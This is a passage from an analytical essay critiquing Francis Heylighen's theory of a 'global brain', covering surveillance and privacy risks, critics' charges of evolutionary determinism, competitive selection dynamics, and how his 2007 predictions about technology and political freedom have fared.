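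But he was just as concerned about democratic governments that care too much. He imagined researchers putting sensors in people's intestines to study digestion and discovering that chocolate is a serious threat to health. Health-conscious people buy the sensors, and doctors then prescribe them to obese patients. Insurers charge chocolate eaters more, the government bans chocolate, and eventually everyone has to carry a sensor. Some sensors give a small electric shock after the second chocolate bar. Other countries use the same devices to enforce religious rules about food and drink.

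The story is speculative, and each step would need a political decision that voters could oppose. Sliwa's historical example is more worrying. Between 1926 and 1972 a Swiss programme took some 600 Yeniche children from their parents and put them in orphanages, mental institutions and prisons. A democracy did this without sensors, so the technology is not the root of the problem, though it would make such a programme easier to run. Sliwa also noticed how quickly people get used to rules, such as stopping at red lights and fastening seat belts, and thought they might come to accept surveillance inside their own bodies in the same way. Heylighen had used traffic rules to show that people gain freedom by following them.

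Heylighen's privacy reply works fairly well for web learning, but he expected the global brain to do much more than improve links. In his 2007 paper, a person only has to think "It's time to go home" for a taxi to arrive, drive to the right address and take the fare from an electronic account. This requires identifying and locating the person. Sliwa's health monitors would require the same, because collective frequencies don't show where to send an ambulance.

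The commercial web developed in the opposite direction from Heylighen's design. Search engines, shops and social networks generally keep their profiles of users on their own servers. Heylighen had considered a central database of browsing behaviour a poor fit for a distributed brain, but such databases proved profitable. Governments can use this data too. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency obtained users' data from American internet companies.

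Michael Peters, a philosopher of education, complained in *Wiring the global brain* (PESA Agora, 2019) that the theory was incomplete without an account of who owns the network. According to figures he cited, undersea cables carried 99% of the Internet's data traffic, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used more than half of all international bandwidth. Owning a cable does not mean reading the data it carries, but these figures make it harder to argue that nobody is in charge of the network.

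Engineers have since built parts of what Heylighen wanted. In federated learning, each user's device trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the resulting adjustments. This is close to his idea that profiles should stay with the user, although the adjustments can still reveal something about the data. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they are nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included.

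Adding noise to the counts protects small groups, whose members are the easiest to identify from statistics, but it also hides which links they follow. If the noise typically shifts a count by about 10, a link that 3,000 people follow remains obvious, while one that 3 people follow can't be distinguished from the noise. Heylighen promised both privacy and good links for the most eccentric minorities, which are difficult to provide together.

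### Feedback for rulers

Heylighen blamed the Soviet collapse partly on missing feedback, which surveillance can supply. Ashby showed that a regulator's success is limited by how much information it can carry, so a government that learns more about its people can control them more closely. Heylighen added in 2007 that good control depends on sensitive perception, because a deviation noticed early takes little energy to correct. He was describing living things in general, but secret police can also stop a strike more easily if they hear about it while only a few workers are discussing it.

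Ashby's law can also give a ruler a reason to reduce variety. In the reply to the Borg, society is the regulator and the disturbances come from its environment. A dictator may regard himself as the regulator and his subjects' behaviour as the disturbance. If they do 12 different things and he has 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain. To reduce these to one, he can either acquire 12 responses, which requires more information and probably more police, or restrict his subjects to 3 kinds of behaviour.

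To be free, people need some power to change the ruler's goals or replace him. Heylighen touched on this when he wrote that voters can remove a government that functions badly. Feedback alone does not give people this power, and too much feedback can take it away, because a secret ballot protects voters only if the government cannot find out how each person voted.

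## Whether a benign global brain is inevitable

In 2007 Heylighen called global integration likely, desirable and "in fact, inescapable". He believed that probably only a major catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop it. If he was right, the dangers of a global brain matter more, because people probably couldn't stop building it once they saw where it was leading.

### Rayward's criticism

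The Australian information scientist W. Boyd Rayward had already objected to such claims in *H.G. Wells's idea of a World Brain* (1999). In the 1930s, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large staff would constantly index everything humanity knew, and anyone could consult the result. Wells expected it to give people a common purpose and lead to world peace. Rayward argued that the proposal belonged to a system of thought that involved social repression and control.

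Alex Wright writes in *H. G. Wells’s World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker* that Wells hoped the World Brain would create "a common ideology" and bring people to see the world in roughly the same way. Wells imagined his ideal society being run by the "Samurai", a class of highly trained people who select themselves.

Rayward extended the criticism to later accounts of the global brain, whether or not the writers had read Wells. He said they all share an "evolutionary determinism", the belief that a living, conscious superorganism is emerging from human society. He distinguished this superorganism from new political arrangements and inventions such as the telephone, which also change people's lives. He thought it would be a being that ordinary people could not understand, and that it would require them to subordinate their will, intelligence and interests to it. They would lose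 some of their independence in return for a promise of general social improvement. He thought such a system might come to express totalitarian values.

Heylighen and his colleagues knew of the article, since the bibliography on Principia Cybernetica Web links to it. Heylighen came closest to a reply in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, where he cited Rayward and called the Web more open and democratic than the centralized systems people had imagined earlier. He also criticized Wells and other planners of universal encyclopaedias for relying too much on rational organization.

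This is a fair answer to the part about Wells, because nobody appointed an elite like his Samurai to run the Web, but it does not answer the charge of determinism. A process without a centre can be just as hard to refuse. No government ordered people to buy smartphones, but someone without one now has trouble with many banks and car parks. Wright also doubts that the centre has disappeared. He compares today's leading AI specialists to the Samurai, and points to the many largely unseen workers who label data and check the systems' answers.

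### Selection without a purpose

"Evolutionary determinism" can mean that evolution aims at a goal, which is teleology, or only that a process has a predictable result. Heylighen can reject the first charge because his FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web explains global integration by selection. People and groups who take part in the emerging network gain an advantage, and others have to imitate them or fall behind. For example, a shop that sells online takes customers from one that does not, and once enough shops sell online, staying offline becomes too expensive, whether or not any shopkeeper wants a global brain.

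The second charge fits him better. He wrote that something like a global brain would "necessarily evolve", whether or not people consciously wanted it. Later on the same page he said that nobody knows humanity's future, and that people should try to understand the process so that they can steer it. These statements are compatible, because people may be able to steer a process they cannot prevent. But if people have to steer the global brain to make it benign, evolution does not guarantee that it will be benign.

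In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen admitted that the theory of evolution gives "surprisingly little support" to the idea of steady progress towards integration. He accused some other writers, including Peter Russell and Gottfried Mayer-Kress, of wishful thinking. They had suggested that a new level of organization might appear when the world's population approached 10 billion, the supposed number of neurons in a brain. Heylighen pointed out that the usual estimate of neurons had since risen to 100 billion.

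### Whether what spreads is good

Even if selection spreads the global brain, people may not be better off for it. Heylighen and Campbell explained why in 1995 with the example of trees in a forest. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so they have to grow taller as well. They all end up with about as much light as before, but they have used more resources to grow wood, and the wind can knock them over more easily.

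They put this in general terms. Let A be what one system gains by a change, and ΔF the resulting change for the system it competes with. The total effect is

A + ΔF

Selection can favour the change whenever A is positive, even if the total is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two short trees each get a benefit of 10 from the sun. Growing tall uses up 2 of a tree's benefit but lets it take 4 from a shorter neighbour. The first tree to grow tall ends up with 10 + 4 − 2 = 12, a gain of 2 (A = 2). Its neighbour drops to 6, a loss of 4 (ΔF = −4), so the total effect is −2. The neighbour then does better by growing tall too, because two tall trees get 10 − 2 = 8 each. Both are now worse off than at the start, and neither can go back alone without dropping to 6.

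The FAQ's argument has the same form. Someone gains an advantage, and the others copy them to avoid falling behind. That may be enough to show that nearly everyone will join, but they could all end up worse off, with 8 instead of 10. Heylighen and Campbell gave the example of soft drink companies, which make such similar products that they can win customers from each other only by advertising more. Advertising may end up accounting for over half the price.

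Heylighen pointed out that knowledge, unlike light, is not used up when people share it. Web learning would also collect users' experience without extra effort from them, which removes the temptation to leave the work to others. A global brain might then resemble a lichen, in which an alga and a fungus each supply what the other cannot make. ΔF would then be positive, and everyone would gain.

This works well for an encyclopaedia, but Heylighen also built his case for the global brain on the scarcity of attention. An hour that someone spends on one website is lost to the others, so a network that helps people share knowledge can also make publishers compete for readers. If an exaggerated headline attracts more readers than an accurate one, other publishers have a reason to exaggerate too.

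Human nature makes a good outcome even less certain. Worker ants are sterile and can pass on their genes only by helping the queen reproduce, so they gain little by working against the colony. Humans can have their own children, and they compete with the people they cooperate with. Heylighen and Campbell concluded that evolution had produced "a profoundly ambivalent social animal", torn between its own interests and those of the group.

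They thought people in leading positions had the best opportunities to exploit this. Coordination is so useful that a group with a greedy leader can still do better than a group with no leader. Their example was American chief executives, who reportedly earned about 200 times, and occasionally 2,000 times, as much as their lowest-paid workers. By the same reasoning, selection could preserve a global brain whose managers took a great deal for themselves, as long as it worked better than the alternatives.

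Heylighen later drew on a more hopeful argument by the Australian writer John Stewart. Stewart thought that whoever took control of a group, even for selfish reasons, would eventually manage it efficiently and suppress abuses, because rulers profit when the group works well. This gives rulers a reason to stop their subjects from cheating each other, but much less reason to limit their own share.

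Solidarity is also a problem on a world scale. Heylighen and Campbell noted that an outside threat is one of the best-known causes of peace within a group, and that insecure leaders exploit this by stirring up hostility to outsiders. A united world would have no outsiders to fear. They hoped that education and a convincing design for a world government might help, and called the design and creation of such an order "our highest priority", which suggests that they did not think it was inevitable.

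### A new utopia

In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) argued that people had become too pessimistic and needed a positive picture of the future to work towards. He thought earlier utopias had failed because their supporters ignored the complexity of society and the contradictions in human nature, and that evolutionary psychology and the study of complex systems now made a more realistic utopia possible. He admitted that realism conflicted with the simple, attractive picture a utopia needs, and offered the global brain as a compromise.

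His evidence came largely from work he had published with Jan Bernheim in 2000. Life expectancy, wealth, education, democracy, safety and even average IQ had been rising worldwide for at least a century. Heylighen and Bernheim also found, from surveys of life satisfaction, that people were happier in countries with more health, wealth, safety, knowledge, freedom and equality. Heylighen took this as a sign that people everywhere want much the same things.

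The improvements were real, but most of them came before the Web, so they are not evidence of what it would do. The same century included two world wars, and an average can rise over a hundred years even if tens of millions of people die in one of those decades.

Heylighen conceded one serious danger, writing on the first page that social change had become much more unstable, unpredictable and uncontrollable, which raised the risk of major catastrophes. But he did not return to that risk in "Utopia or distopia", his section on people's fears about the global brain, which covered the hive mind, privacy, freedom, runaway machines and inequality. He presented these fears as "worries and misunderstandings" and conceded almost nothing about any of them.

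He was more open about misuse in the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, where he wrote that people could use a global brain to learn to build a bomb, to spread racist propaganda or to find others for a hate group. He also expected it to have unwanted side effects, as markets do, and suggested that an international body might sometimes have to change its rules. This position is sensible, but it makes a good outcome depend on politics.

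### The predictions of 2007

Unusually, Heylighen said what would count against his model. He expected most of the developments he described to take place within 10 to 20 years, that is, between 2017 and 2027. He wrote that one failed prediction should only make people think harder, but the refutation of several would be "sufficient ground to abandon the model".

Heylighen's predictions about technology were mostly accurate. In 2001 the Brussels public transport company had a website that combined tram, bus and metro timetables to find the quickest route. Heylighen expected later versions to follow travellers by satellite, correct them when they took a wrong turn, charge them automatically and find them seats in private cars. Smartphone maps, contactless payment and ride-sharing apps now do most of this. He was also right that people would talk to computers and that software would learn associations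 from the behaviour of millions of users. The fully automatic distribution network he predicted is less complete. Robots move goods around many warehouses, but people still make most deliveries.

Heylighen's political expectations have fared much worse. He answered the charge of totalitarianism by saying that he was mostly extrapolating existing trends toward more freedom, individualism, democracy and decentralization. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, found that more countries lost freedom than gained it in every year from 2006 to 2024. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. The trend he relied on therefore reversed at about the time his paper came out.

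A defender could say that two decades are a short time. Democracy also retreated in the 1930s and later recovered, and global life expectancy has continued to rise, from about 67 years in 2000 to about 73 in 2024. But Heylighen predicted that freedom would grow because integration would give people more choices and make it harder for any one organization to dominate the rest. Between 2007 and 2024, the share of humanity using the Internet rose from about a fifth to about two-thirds, while political freedom declined. Other causes may explain the decline, but any effect of integration was too weak to prevent it.

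Heylighen also expected the free flow of information to make it harder for authoritarian governments to plan repression or war, and he thought growing interdependence would discourage war further. But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though much of Europe was buying its gas. Heylighen thought more efficient markets would reduce economic instability, but the worst financial crisis since the 1930s began the year his 2007 paper appeared.

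The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web called it "very unlikely" that the global brain would split into rival systems. Heylighen argued that a country that cut itself off would lose access to goods, knowledge and new technology, citing North Korea and communist Albania as examples. Even between two blocs of similar size, as in the Cold War, a small lead in technology would keep growing, and the weaker bloc would eventually have to open up.

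Heylighen's argument assumes that a country must accept either all kinds of exchange or none. China blocks Google, Facebook and Wikipedia, but it trades with nearly every country and has become the world's second-largest economy. It took in foreign goods, investment and science while keeping out much of the political discussion. Russia passed a law in 2019 meant to let its part of the Internet run separately, and blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Both countries' networks still use the same technical standards as the rest of the world and exchange data with it, so the Internet has not split completely. Heylighen was right that few governments would give up the economic benefits of connection, but he underestimated how well they could keep those benefits while restricting the free exchange of ideas.

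Whether all this meets Heylighen's condition for dropping the model depends on which claims count as part of the model. His formal list of predictions was mostly about technology and the economy, and much of it has held up, but he acknowledged that a simpler theory of globalization could have produced most of those predictions. The belief that integration makes people freer distinguished his superorganism from the one his critics feared, and that belief has held up least well.

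### Control in human hands

The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web also rejected the fear that AI would replace humanity, saying that "Control will always remain in human hands". It argued that evolution keeps parts that have proved useful and builds on them, so a human brain with a tool will always be better than the tool alone. Chess is a counterexample. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but chess programs then improved so much that a human partner added little. Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments in 2024, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where the people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since then, so it is probably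 now the better of the two more often. Evolution can also keep a part without leaving it in control. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus.

### Heylighen's later doubts

Heylighen became more worried about the side effects. In *Return to Eden?* (2015) he still expected an intelligence spread across people and machines to solve most of humanity's problems within a few decades, but he now thought serious disturbances were likely along the way. A failure in one part of a tightly connected system could set off failures in others. People might lose abilities they no longer used, and the values of the new order could clash with older ones. He also feared "psychological parasites" that would make people lose touch with reality.

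He suggested ways to contain these dangers but said he could not predict how severe they would be. Of these dangers, the parasites are the most awkward for his theory. They spread by capturing attention, whether or not they help the people who pass them on, and a network that carries useful ideas faster also carries parasites faster.
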